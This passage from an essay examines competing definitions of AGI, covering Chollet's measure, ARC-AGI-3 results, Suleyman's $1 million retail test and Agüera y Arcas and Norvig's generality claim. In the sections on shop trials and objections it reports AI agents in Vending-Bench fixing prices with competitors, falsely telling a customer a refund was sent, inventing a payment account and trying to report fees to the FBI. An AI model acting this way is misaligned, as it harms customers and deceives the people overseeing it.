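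Suppose a tester invents a card game and explains the rules in a prompt. The model plays well, but in a new conversation the next day it can no longer state the rules. This is in-context learning without continual learning. Few people would say that a friend who forgot a game overnight had learned it, though they would agree the friend had picked it up quickly.

The tester must also decide how much practice to allow. DQN eventually played many Atari games as well as a person or better, so it would pass on those games with unlimited practice but fail with only the half hour a person might need. Shanahan's definition doesn't mention learning speed, but his complaint about DQN suggests he thought it mattered.

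A fairer method is to set a skill level in advance and compare how much practice each learner needs to reach it. Measuring speed alone would be a mistake, since a system that becomes a mediocre player in ten minutes may never improve.

### Chollet's measure of intelligence

The nearest formal version of Shanahan's idea comes from the AI researcher François Chollet. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. He insisted that "high skill is not high intelligence", because developers can give a program almost any amount of skill at a known task by building in the knowledge or supplying endless training data. In simplified form, his measure is:

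Intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

The full version also averages over the different courses of training that a system might go through. The terms have the following meanings:

- Value is how much the tester cares about the task. A tester interested in human-like intelligence gives no value to tasks that are irrelevant to people.
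- Skill is the level at which the task counts as solved.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the system can't get from what it had at the start or from the simplest program that does perfectly in training.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the system had at the start.
- Experience is the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives during training.

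Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty, the least familiar of these, with a program that must label points on a line as true or false. Its training data are two points, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The rule "true if greater than zero" is short and fits both points, but it mislabels the test point, −0.1, which is true. A program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets the test point right, but it is longer. The extra length is the part of the solution that the simple rule lacks.

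The example below uses invented numbers for three systems that all reach the same skill at a task with a value of 1.

| | Skill | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow learner | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Solution built in | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The slow learner's experience can exceed 1 because Chollet counts the same information again each time the learner fails to absorb it. The system with a built-in solution scores zero because it had nothing left to learn. A system that knows everything at release and can't acquire a skill therefore scores zero on Chollet's measure and also fails Shanahan's definition.

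Nobody can calculate these scores for a real system, because Chollet defines priors, experience and difficulty by the lengths of shortest programs. Legg and Hutter's formula has the same problem. Chollet meant his measure as a guide to designing tests and didn't present it as the one true definition.

Legg and Hutter average over every environment that a computer could simulate, but Chollet thinks a measure of intelligence makes sense only for a chosen range of tasks, and he recommends the human range. That range is narrower than it seems to us. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points on a map, but when psychologists asked for the longest route, people did worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. Shanahan's phrase "as broad a range of tasks as a human" also refers to a particular range, so it doesn't require a system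 to be able to learn everything.

### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's paper also introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist and that some pursue goals. They contain no words or cultural symbols, so a system can't do well just by knowing a lot.

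The test remained difficult for AI systems for years, but its format eventually became familiar. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, believes that recent models had trained on many similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours while solving a puzzle, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. A model can therefore score highly on a test of learning because it has already learned that kind of puzzle.

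ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player gets no instructions. It has to work out the rules and the goal by pressing keys or clicking on cells and seeing what happens, and then carry out a plan. An easy opening level introduces each game, and later levels combine what the player has learned. There are 25 public games for demonstration and 110 private ones, which are harder and deliberately different from the public ones. The foundation uses half of the private games to test commercial models and keeps the other half for its competition.

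The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level, the foundation divides the human number of actions by the AI's number and squares the result:

Level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If people need 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI gets 25%. If it needs 40, it gets about 6%. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for using fewer actions than people. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves.

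To measure human performance, the foundation recruited 486 members of the public and had ten people try each game. It accepted a game only if at least two of the ten completed it. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game met this requirement, although many participants failed at particular games. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. An ordinary participant could therefore score well below 100%.

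At the release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score among leading models, at 0.50%. Completing only the easy first level of a five-level game at human speed is worth 6.7%, so the models were making almost no progress.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the same model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations so that they still fit in the context window.

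| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. This is most likely because Astra could work out the rules of most games but didn't always write down what it would need later. For example, if it discovers that clicking a blue square turns an arm but leaves this out of its notes, it has to discover it again. OpenAI had already seen a similar effect with an earlier model. In July 2026, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that retaining GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing the conversation had tripled its scores.

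The Standard harness gives every company's model the same conditions, so its scores are the better basis for comparing models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which The Next Web's own launch coverage had also used. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement was still very large, but much smaller than the popular comparison suggested.

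The Provider Adapter score is arguably more relevant to Shanahan's definition. People keep their train of thought from one move to the next, so the comparison is less equal when a model can't. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. A very capable learner should know what to write down, but failing to do so is more a weakness in managing memory than in learning new rules.

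A harness can also contain so much human help that the score no longer measures the model. In early tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game without a harness and 97.1% with one that Duke University researchers had built while working on a few public games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. This objection applies less to the Provider Adapter because its two features are general ones for managing long conversations.

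With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average it used about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could solve the games. Astra also kept notes on objects, positions, rules and unfinished plans, in a compact notation that it made up as it played. In these games, at least, it used the kind of description that Shanahan had found missing in DQN.

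### Why a near-perfect score doesn't establish AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This is close to Shanahan's definition, with a speed requirement added. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called Astra "a meaningful step change" and praised how efficiently it learns. But the foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and it said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score wouldn't be proof of AGI.

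One reason is that the test is narrow. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike much of what people learn to do. Someone learning to manage a shop has to deal with suppliers who change their minds and customers whose complaints vary each week, and the job has no set end. Aguilera Briones raised a similar objection to the ARC tests, which he thought might measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. ARC-AGI-3 covers more than the earlier puzzles because the player must explore and discover the goal, but it is still a collection of grid games. A broader test would also include learning, for example, the grammar of an invented language, an unfamiliar accounting program and the preferences of a difficult client.

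The score also leaves out most of the denominator in Chollet's formula. It counts the actions a model takes in a new game, which is a measure of experience, but not the relevant knowledge the model brings from training. Two models could get the same score, one through a general ability to explore and the other through practice on thousands of similar games. The private games make memorised answers unlikely but can't rule out practice with the format, so the score alone doesn't show which explanation is right for Astra.

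Efficiency in actions differs from efficiency in money or computation. Astra's runs cost $26,098 with the Standard harness and $18,817 with the Provider Adapter, or about $475 and $340 per game over 55 games. The human participants received about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed. If "as efficiently as a human" includes cost, Astra was still far behind. Shanahan's wording has no such condition, and prices for a given level of ability tend to fall.

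### Whether the learning has to last

ARC-AGI-3 measures learning within a single game, but not whether a system remembers the game a week later or can use its lessons at work. Results from OpenAI and ARC Prize show that a model does much better when it keeps what it has learned from one move to the next, but this is retention within one task. There is much less evidence on continual learning. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, but that result is too old to establish what later systems can do.

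Demis Hassabis says AGI still needs continual learning. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, a forum post about an episode of the company's podcast, explains that people learn at every moment, while AI systems learn only every few months, when developers carry out a new training run. His view is relevant because his company builds AI systems, but it is a judgement about what AGI needs and doesn't measure what a particular model can retain.

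There are good reasons to count in-context learning as learning. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig treat it as a sign of generality, and a model that masters an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a person has learned something in any ordinary sense. Chollet's basic formula doesn't require lasting learning. It assumes, for simplicity, that a system starts each task with a blank state, although he notes that it could be extended to cover learning over a lifetime.

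An assistant that keeps notes in a file between conversations can store skills there as well as facts. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a more elaborate harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find its way, then one for fighting and one to predict the patrols' movements. A system that keeps such programs and reuses them in later tasks has retained a skill without any change to its weights. However, ARC Prize describes tools that Astra made for each game, not a growing collection that made it better at later games.

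The stronger argument for lasting learning is the breadth Shanahan requires. A person can learn some tasks in an afternoon, and in-context learning may be enough for those. Others take months, such as speaking a foreign language, editing a newspaper or diagnosing faults in old machinery. People learn these by building on thousands of earlier attempts, many of which taught them something they couldn't easily put into words. A system that can learn only what fits into one session, or into notes it can usefully reread, will miss some of these tasks, so its range will be narrower than a human's. Shanahan's definition therefore requires some form of lasting learning, whether in the system's weights or in a file.

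A test could resemble training a new employee. The tester would teach the system an invented claims procedure over several weeks, correct its mistakes, and give it new cases a month later. The lessons would no longer be in the prompt, but the system could use whatever memory it normally has. A control group of people would get the same lessons and the same break. The tester would also have to retest the system on some older tasks, because training a neural network on something new can damage what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

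## Suleyman: turning $100,000 into $1 million

Mustafa Suleyman proposed a "modern Turing test" in which a person gives an AI $100,000 and tells it to "make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months". Running a business requires learning, memory and planning together. In Alan Turing's original test, from 1950, human judges chat by text and guess whether the other party is a machine. Suleyman thought chatbots had almost passed that test by 2023, but this hadn't shown what tasks they could complete.

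Suleyman expects the AI to research and design a product, deal with manufacturers and logistics companies, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. If it chose to sell a folding lunchbox, it would have to find a factory that can make the lunchbox cheaply enough, arrange the shipping, write the listing, buy advertisements and reorder before the stock runs out. GPT-4 could outline such a plan in 2023, so a plan alone doesn't count. People may approve some steps, open the bank account and sign the contracts, but the AI must do the rest.

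In 2023, Suleyman thought AI still needed better planning, a reliable memory and access to current information about things like components and shipping. He was most concerned with hierarchical planning, which means breaking a goal into smaller goals and fitting the results together. If the AI gets the weight of the lunchbox wrong in the first week, for example, it will also get the shipping cost, the price and the advertising budget wrong.

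### Suleyman's two concepts

The test is for artificial capable intelligence (ACI), and passing it would not make an AI an AGI in Suleyman's sense. In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, he describes AGI as AI that can perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. Such a system would have to outdo the best mathematicians, lawyers and novelists, whereas an AI could pass the $1 million test by selling a product such as lunchboxes, without matching any of these experts.

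Since then he has described AGI in several other ways. In The Verge's *Microsoft’s AI boss and Sam Altman disagree* (2024), he described it as a general-purpose learning system that can perform in many human-level environments, including physical labour. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he wrote that AGI is "often seen as" the point at which AI matches human performance at all tasks. He no longer mentioned the smartest humans, and he didn't say whether he accepted the common view. NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control* (January 2026) reported that he regards AGI as an intermediate stage before superintelligence, but this doesn't set a threshold for either.

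A month later, in an interview with the *Financial Times*, he distinguished two kinds of AGI. According to Stellar Moments' summary, *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026), "professional-grade AGI" can do most of a regular professional's daily tasks, and he expected it within 12 to 18 months. "Organizational AGI" is a coordinated team of such systems that can run a large institution, and he expected it in two or three years. An AI that drafts contracts as well as an ordinary solicitor would be progress towards professional-grade AGI but could still be far from the AGI described in his book. Suleyman's forecast of AGI is therefore ambiguous unless it is cited with the kind he meant.

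The interview also caused confusion over what AI would automate. TechRadar's *I think we’re going to have a human-level performance on most* quotes Suleyman as saying that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people. Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, reported this under a headline about "all white-collar work". In The Verge's *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, an interviewer challenged him on the forecast in June, and he insisted that he had meant tasks, not jobs.

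The same distinction separates professional-grade AGI from ACI. An AI might do most of the job's tasks well, such as writing listings, comparing factory quotes and designing advertisements, yet ruin the business by advertising a colour that the factory has stopped making. Professional-grade AGI could therefore arrive before ACI, although Suleyman expects ACI first.

His forecasts of when an AI will pass the test have also changed. In 2023 he thought one might pass in as little as two years. In December 2025, according to Ray Data Co's *Moonshots EP 216* (2025), he expected one to pass by about 2027. By February 2026 he expected it to happen that year. The first forecast was too early by his own account, since he was still waiting for a pass after two years.

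### Turning the idea into an experiment

Suleyman's instruction leaves open what it means to "make" $1 million. It could refer to sales, to profit or to the final bank balance. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* takes it to be a profit of $1 million, while Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* describes turning $100,000 into $1 million, which requires a profit of $900,000. Suppose the lunchbox sells for $20 and costs $15 in total to make, ship and advertise:

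| Meaning of "make $1 million" | Lunchboxes sold | Sales | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million in sales | 50,000 | $1 million | $250,000 |
| $100,000 becomes $1 million | 180,000 | $3.6 million | $900,000 |
| $1 million in profit | 200,000 | $4 million | $1 million |

The middle version is the most natural, and Suleyman has since spoken of a tenfold return. The organisers should count only the cash left after all bills are paid, including the cost of running the AI. Otherwise, the AI could appear to pass because its total includes the value of stock that nobody wants.

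The time limit makes the test demanding, because money must grow by about 47% a month to increase tenfold in six months. With the lunchbox, each $15 spent comes back as $20, so the AI would have to invest everything, sell all the stock and reinvest the proceeds about eight times. That leaves roughly three weeks for each round of manufacturing, shipping and selling, and each round has to be a third larger than the last. A business that doubled its money in six months would be a great success by most standards but would fail the test. Loans or credit from suppliers would make the target easier to reach, so the rules must state whether the AI may use them.

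The organisers also need a company to own the business and a person to sign for it. Both will be responsible for any unsafe product or false advertisement, so they need the right to veto the AI's plans. But a veto can help the AI. If someone with retail experience rejects four products as too risky and approves a fifth, which sells well, that person has done part of the AI's job. One solution is to give the veto to a lawyer who checks whether a plan is legal and safe without seeing how much the AI expects to earn from it. The organisers would publish every veto.

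Less obvious kinds of help would also count, such as a friendly introduction to a factory or news coverage, since people might buy a lunchbox just because an AI was selling it. The organisers should therefore avoid publicity until the experiment is over.

Finally, the organisers need to know how people would do under the same conditions. They could give $100,000 each to experienced online sellers and to adults who have never run a shop, with the same time limit, platform and lawyer. If the experienced sellers also made large profits, the AI's success might be due to a good year for online shops. The organisers would also have to decide whether the people may use AI, as many sellers now do.

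### How much luck could explain

An AI with no business skill could pass by gambling. In a fair gamble, the average payout equals the stake, so a gambler who starts with $100,000 ends with $100,000 on average. Let p be the chance of ending with at least $1 million. Since the gambler can't end with less than nothing, the average must be at least p × $1 million. This gives:

p × $1,000,000 ≤ $100,000, so p ≤ 0.1

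The chance of success is therefore at most one in ten, however the gambler bets. A single bet with a one-in-ten chance of paying out ten times the stake reaches this limit.

If a thousand people each let an AI gamble $100,000 in this way, about a hundred of the AIs would make a million, and those would probably be the ones in the news. A commenter on Language Log raised a similar concern about products and asked how many failures the AI is allowed before and after a "one-hit wonder". He thought a lucky success would be especially plausible with gag gifts, because most fail but a few make a lot of money.

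The organisers can deal with this by fixing the number of runs in advance and reporting all of them. Over 20 independent runs, an AI with a one-in-ten chance each time would get the following results by luck:

| Successes in 20 runs | Probability |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 88% |
| At least 2 | 61% |
| At least 3 | 32% |
| At least 4 | 13% |
| At least 5 | 4% |

One success in 20 runs would be almost no evidence of skill, while five or more would be fairly good evidence. But a pass mark of five would fail some capable systems. An AI with a true success rate of 20%, twice the best a gambler can do, would reach five successes only 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 30% would do so about 76% of the time. More runs would separate skill from luck better, but 20 runs already require $2 million in starting money.

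The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If all 20 copies of an AI sell lunchboxes in the same summer, a fad could make them all succeed, or a new tariff could make them all fail. The organisers should spread the runs over different products and seasons.

A shop also isn't exactly a fair gamble. If the average online shop returned 20% more than its owner invested, the limit on p would rise from 10% to 12%, and the chance of five or more lucky successes in 20 runs from 4% to 8%. Human sellers' results are therefore a better baseline than the 10% limit.

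Counting only passes can give a higher score to the AI that is worse at business. Suppose one AI ends all 20 runs with $250,000, while another ends two runs with $1 million and the other 18 with nothing. The first has turned $2 million into $5 million without a single pass, while the second has two passes but has only got its $2 million back. The organisers should publish the final balance of every run as well as the number of passes.

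### Trials with real and simulated money

The boldest claim that an AI has passed this test concerns Truth Terminal, an AI agent that the researcher Andy Ayrey released on X in 2024. According to Metatrends' *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously*, the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin. It then promoted a memecoin, a cryptocurrency based on a joke, and its wallet grew to more than $1 million. The newsletter concludes that Truth Terminal "proved it’s possible" for an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million.

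The gain was twentyfold, but it is weak evidence of ACI. Truth Terminal didn't design a product, negotiate with a factory or run a shop. The gain is also a single success that people noticed afterwards, and the luck calculation shows that such a success proves little. The wallet's value depended on the coin's market price, which would have fallen if the owner had tried to sell a large holding at once. Suleyman evidently didn't consider it a pass, since he was still predicting the first pass in February 2026.

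Trials of AI-run shops are closer to his idea but involve much less money. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people filled the shelves. The shop's value fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. Claude sold metal cubes at a loss, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15.

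Newer models ran the office shop more profitably, but customers could still manipulate them. When journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* tried a version in their newsroom in late 2025, they persuaded it to give its stock away, and it lost more than $1,000.

Andon Labs also built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an AI runs a vending machine. The AI starts with $500, pays a small daily fee, orders goods by email and sets the prices. In the original version, from early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But Claude's results varied widely between runs. In its worst run, it sold nothing, decided the business had closed, and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

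A year later, in a new version that simulates a full year, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 from the same $500. This sixteenfold increase exceeds the tenfold increase Suleyman's test requires, but a simulated vending machine is a much easier business to grow. Its customers don't leave bad reviews, no rival copies its products, and $500 can multiply in a market that is too small for $100,000 worth of drinks. None of these trials was the modern Turing test, which requires a real retail business, the full $100,000 and a limit of a few months.

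### Objections

Profit is a narrow measure of ability. Language Log points out that many intelligent and capable people would refuse to play such a game or be bad at it. People in other fields might just as well define ACI by success in their own work, such as managing a lawsuit, running a psychology experiment or remodelling a house. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues similarly say that OpenAI's definition reduces complex scientific and social questions to economic ones. The criticism has less force against Suleyman, who doesn't claim that his test measures intelligence. But he does claim that AIs that pass will also be able to help win elections and run infrastructure, and running a successful lunchbox business is poor evidence of either ability.

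It matters less that most people would fail. Another commenter on Language Log, Kenny Easwaran, replied that the test is meant to show whether a system will make a big difference in the world by itself, not to detect human-level intelligence. Anyone who can reliably turn $100,000 into $1 million, he wrote, will quickly gain a lot of wealth and power. This is a good defence of the test as a warning sign. It also means that failing it is weak evidence about whether a system meets Legg's definition of AGI, which requires only what people can typically do.

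Easwaran's argument depends on the word "reliably", and success may not stay reliable. If thousands of people use the same AI to sell lunchboxes, the copies will undercut each other's prices and bid up the cost of advertising. An AI that passes one year could fail the next without becoming less capable. Most exams don't have this problem, because one candidate's good answer doesn't make the question harder for the others.

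A profit target can also reward misconduct. An AI could invent customer reviews, copy a patented design or sell a toy despite evidence that it's dangerous, and the complaints might not arrive until after the deadline. In the newer version of Vending-Bench, which instructed the AI to do whatever it took to maximise the balance, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on prices with competitors and told a customer that it had sent a refund when it hadn't. The organisers could disqualify any run that breaks the law, hold back part of the money for refunds, and wait several months before announcing the result.

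Suleyman wrote in 2023 that there should be a discussion, and probably a pause, before anyone released an AI that could pass the test. In September 2026 he warned that AIs that set their own goals, earn money and own assets could compete with people for resources, as Dima (2026) reports in *Inteligența artificială ar putea rivaliza cu oamenii*. His warning doesn't rule out the test, because people set the goal and can keep the money in their own account. But the abilities that would let an AI pass are largely the ones he is worried about.

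The main argument for the test is that long real-world tasks reveal weaknesses that exams miss. An exam question states the problem, and a mistake on one question usually doesn't affect the next. In a business, the AI has to notice problems for itself and deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions. In the office shop, for example, Claude sold goods below cost when customers asked, even though it could have explained in an exam why a shop shouldn't do that.

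Other long projects would have the same advantage without being judged only in dollars. The organisers could add some of Language Log's examples, such as planning and managing a home renovation or running a psychology experiment and writing up the results. The renovation could be judged by whether the kitchen is finished within budget, and the experiment by whether other researchers can repeat it. An AI that managed several such projects with little help would have a stronger claim to ACI than one that could only run a profitable shop.

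## Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: generality as enough

In an October 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig proposed judging a system mainly by the range of tasks it can take on, and concluded that AGI had arrived. They doubted that making money was a good measure of what a machine can do.

### The comparison with ENIAC

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expect people to look back on the chatbots of 2023 as they now look back on ENIAC, the American computer of 1945. Older calculating machines, such as the Differential Analyzer, suited one kind of problem. ENIAC could follow instructions in order, repeat them in loops and choose between them depending on a result, so its operators could set it up for very different calculations. Despite its faults, people now regard it as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

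Norvig later stated the parallel more exactly in an interview, Digital Disruption's *AGI Is Here*. He explained that a machine with these kinds of instruction and a memory it can read and write is as general as a Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer that Alan Turing described in the 1930s. With enough time and memory, such a machine can compute anything that any other computer can.

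More time doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will complete a task. If it misreads a contract, letting it run for another week may not help. ENIAC's slowness affected how long a calculation took, whereas a chatbot's mistakes affect which tasks it can do. The comparison with ENIAC explains what Agüera y Arcas and Norvig mean by generality, but it doesn't prove that chatbots had it.

According to *AGI is not a milestone*, people can only meaningfully decide in retrospect whether a system was AGI, because its effects depend on much more than its abilities. The chatbots of 2023 may well look like ENIAC if the AI of 2050 descends from language models, or more like the Differential Analyzer if it comes from a different design.

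### A checklist of five respects

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig list five respects in which the models of 2023 were already general:

- Topics: the training text covers anything people have written about online.
- Tasks: one model can answer questions, summarise, translate, explain and deal with customers.
- Modalities: popular models handle text and images, and some also handle sound, video or signals from a robot.
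- Languages: a model can converse in dozens of languages, and can translate between two of them even if its training data contain no example translations for that pair.
- Instructability: a user can describe a new task in the prompt, with or without examples, and the model will attempt it.

The argument depends mostly on the last of these, in-context learning. Engineers could widen a system in the other four respects by adding training data for more jobs. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would still call the result narrow, because it could do only the tasks its engineers had thought of. In-context learning extends the range to any task a user can describe in a prompt, which works roughly like a computer program. One of their examples is the invented word "equiantonyms", for opposites with the same number of letters. Someone who reads the definition can suggest "open" and "shut", and a chatbot can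 try too, although nobody built it for this task.

The table applies the five respects to Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997; an imaginary translation model trained on several related tasks; and a typical chatbot of 2023.

| | Deep Blue | Translation model | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | Chess | Whatever its training texts cover | Almost anything people write about online |
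| Tasks | Choosing a move | Translating, identifying a language, correcting grammar | Open-ended |
| Modalities | Chess positions | Text | Text, and sometimes images |
| Languages | None | A hundred | Dozens |
| Instructability | No | No | Yes |

Deep Blue is narrow by every criterion. The translation model covers more languages than the chatbot and nearly as many topics, but if a user asks it to turn a recipe into a shopping list, it will translate the request instead of carrying it out. It may be able to translate between two languages that were not paired in its training data, but that is still translation. Instructability therefore separates the chatbot, which is general, from the translation model, which is narrow.

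By this standard, AGI arrived before 2023. In an interview with MIT's Poggio Lab, Agüera y Arcas described his 2021 chats with LaMDA, a Google model he calls "really dumb" compared with today's. But it could write a short working function that wasn't in its training data, explain why a joke was funny and apply a term he had just defined. He saw no large gap between that and general intelligence. Norvig dates the change to about 2022. A writer whom Willison (2026) quotes agrees that AI has achieved generality but thinks nobody will ever know exactly when. The checklist can't settle the date because it doesn't specify how well a model must do the tasks it attempts.

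### Whether the models were competent

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig make a claim about performance as well as breadth. They claim that the models perform "competently" at pretty much any information task that people can do, that fits into natural language and that has measurable results. This claim is strong and can be checked, but critics tend to read the essay as an argument only about breadth.

Multiplying two five-digit numbers meets all three conditions. People can do it with a pencil, the question fits into a sentence, and the answer is easy to mark. Marcus (2023) remarked that his nine-year-old could do it better than a language model. His reply, *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, written with the computer scientist Ernie Davis, also listed other failures, including writing factual prose, checking whether a claim is true and understanding a full-length book. Marcus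 and Davis offered no measurements, and some of their examples don't fit the conditions. For instance, there is no agreed way to score the cross-examination of a hostile witness.

But Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had conceded much of this. They wrote that the models made simple arithmetic mistakes, invented citations and court cases, and weren't fully qualified to be lawyers or doctors. Hendrycks and colleagues later scored GPT-4 at zero for both on-the-spot reasoning and storing memories between conversations. Recalling last week's shopping list, for example, is clearly an information task that requires such memory. The claim was therefore false as written, although the models of 2023 did many short tasks well.

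How false it looks depends partly on the marking. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig cite research by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, who found that an ability can seem to appear suddenly only because the test gives no partial credit. Suppose the answer to a multiplication has ten digits, and a model gets each digit right with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is q¹⁰:

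| Digits right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The first column is useful to a researcher following a model's progress, because it shows gradual improvement. A customer needs the second, because a single wrong digit makes a bill wrong. "Competently" presumably refers to what the customer gets, which the second column measures.

The weaker argument, without the claim of competence, is that by 2023 one machine could attempt almost any task a user could put into words, and did many of them well enough to be useful. No chess program or translation model could do that, so the change was real. But attempting a task can't be enough, because a program that gives the same reply to every request also accepts any task. Generality needs some minimum level of performance, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig don't say what it is. Google DeepMind's scale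 has a separate label for the chatbots of 2023, "Emerging AGI".

Later models have made the claim more plausible, with GPT-5 getting full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but that doesn't make it true of 2023. Memory was still a problem when Agüera y Arcas spoke to Poggio Lab. He said that a leading model could hold roughly all of *The Lord of the Rings* in its context window, which no person can, but that this wasn't the same as long-term memory. A model tends to perform worse after many changes of instruction in a long conversation because it doesn't forget the old ones.

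### The scorecard and the headline

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig write that general intelligence should be judged with a scorecard of several dimensions rather than a single yes or no, but they answer yes in their headline, "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here".

A yes-or-no test for generality and a scorecard are compatible if they measure different things. The test could determine whether a system is limited to tasks its engineers planned, and the scorecard could grade the systems that aren't. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig do describe a "meaningful discontinuity" between narrow and general intelligence, which is consistent with a yes-or-no test.

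In-context learning also comes in degrees. One model can learn a card game from one page of rules but not from ten, and another needs three examples where a better one needs none. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also use the research on partial credit to argue that general intelligence is continuous. If so, they chose how much of it a system needs before AGI is "already here". In their opening sentence, they claim only that the models had achieved the most important parts of AGI, which is a more careful claim than the headline.

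### Four explanations for reluctance

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give four reasons why most commentators in 2023 wouldn't call the models AGI: doubts about how to measure AGI, commitment to rival theories of AI, a belief that humans or living things are special, and worry about the economic consequences.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig mostly agree with an objection about measurement. They accept that developers tune models to the tests they will face, and that people mistake fluent speech for intelligence. They call the latter the "Chauncey Gardiner effect", after the simple gardener in *Being There* whom everyone takes for a wise man. They propose better tests to address these problems.

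Agüera y Arcas and Norvig question the motives of critics with rival theories when they attribute "ideological commitment" to them, but they also have an argument. Some critics hold that a machine must reason with explicit symbols and logical rules to count as intelligent, however well it does without them. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reply that a good test should be sufficient, and that if it isn't, the critics should improve it. They usefully distinguish these critics from others who only predict that machines without such symbols will fail, which results can settle. Their supporting point that a neural network can approximate any function a computer can compute is weaker, because training may not find the suitable network even though one exists.

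The explanation from human exceptionalism includes one argument, that a finding about consciousness wouldn't change how well a system does any task. The rest of it, like the economic explanation, describes a motive, and people's motives don't settle whether the models were general. A translator who fears losing her job may still be right that a chatbot mistranslates legal documents. Supporters have motives too. Agüera y Arcas works for a company that sells AI, and Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus suggest in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that looser definitions of AGI have often accompanied commercial incentives.

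The list also lacks the most obvious reason for reluctance, which is that someone has tried the models and thinks they fail too often.

### Marcus's reply and the answers to it

Marcus and Davis mainly accuse Agüera y Arcas and Norvig of lowering the bar for AGI. In 2022, after consulting Goertzel and Legg, Marcus had drawn up criteria for AGI for a bet he wanted to make with Elon Musk. He thought the models of 2023 didn't meet them, above all because they weren't reliable. He also asked Legg on X whether he accepted the essay's argument, and took Legg's answer as confirmation that the essay lowered the bar.

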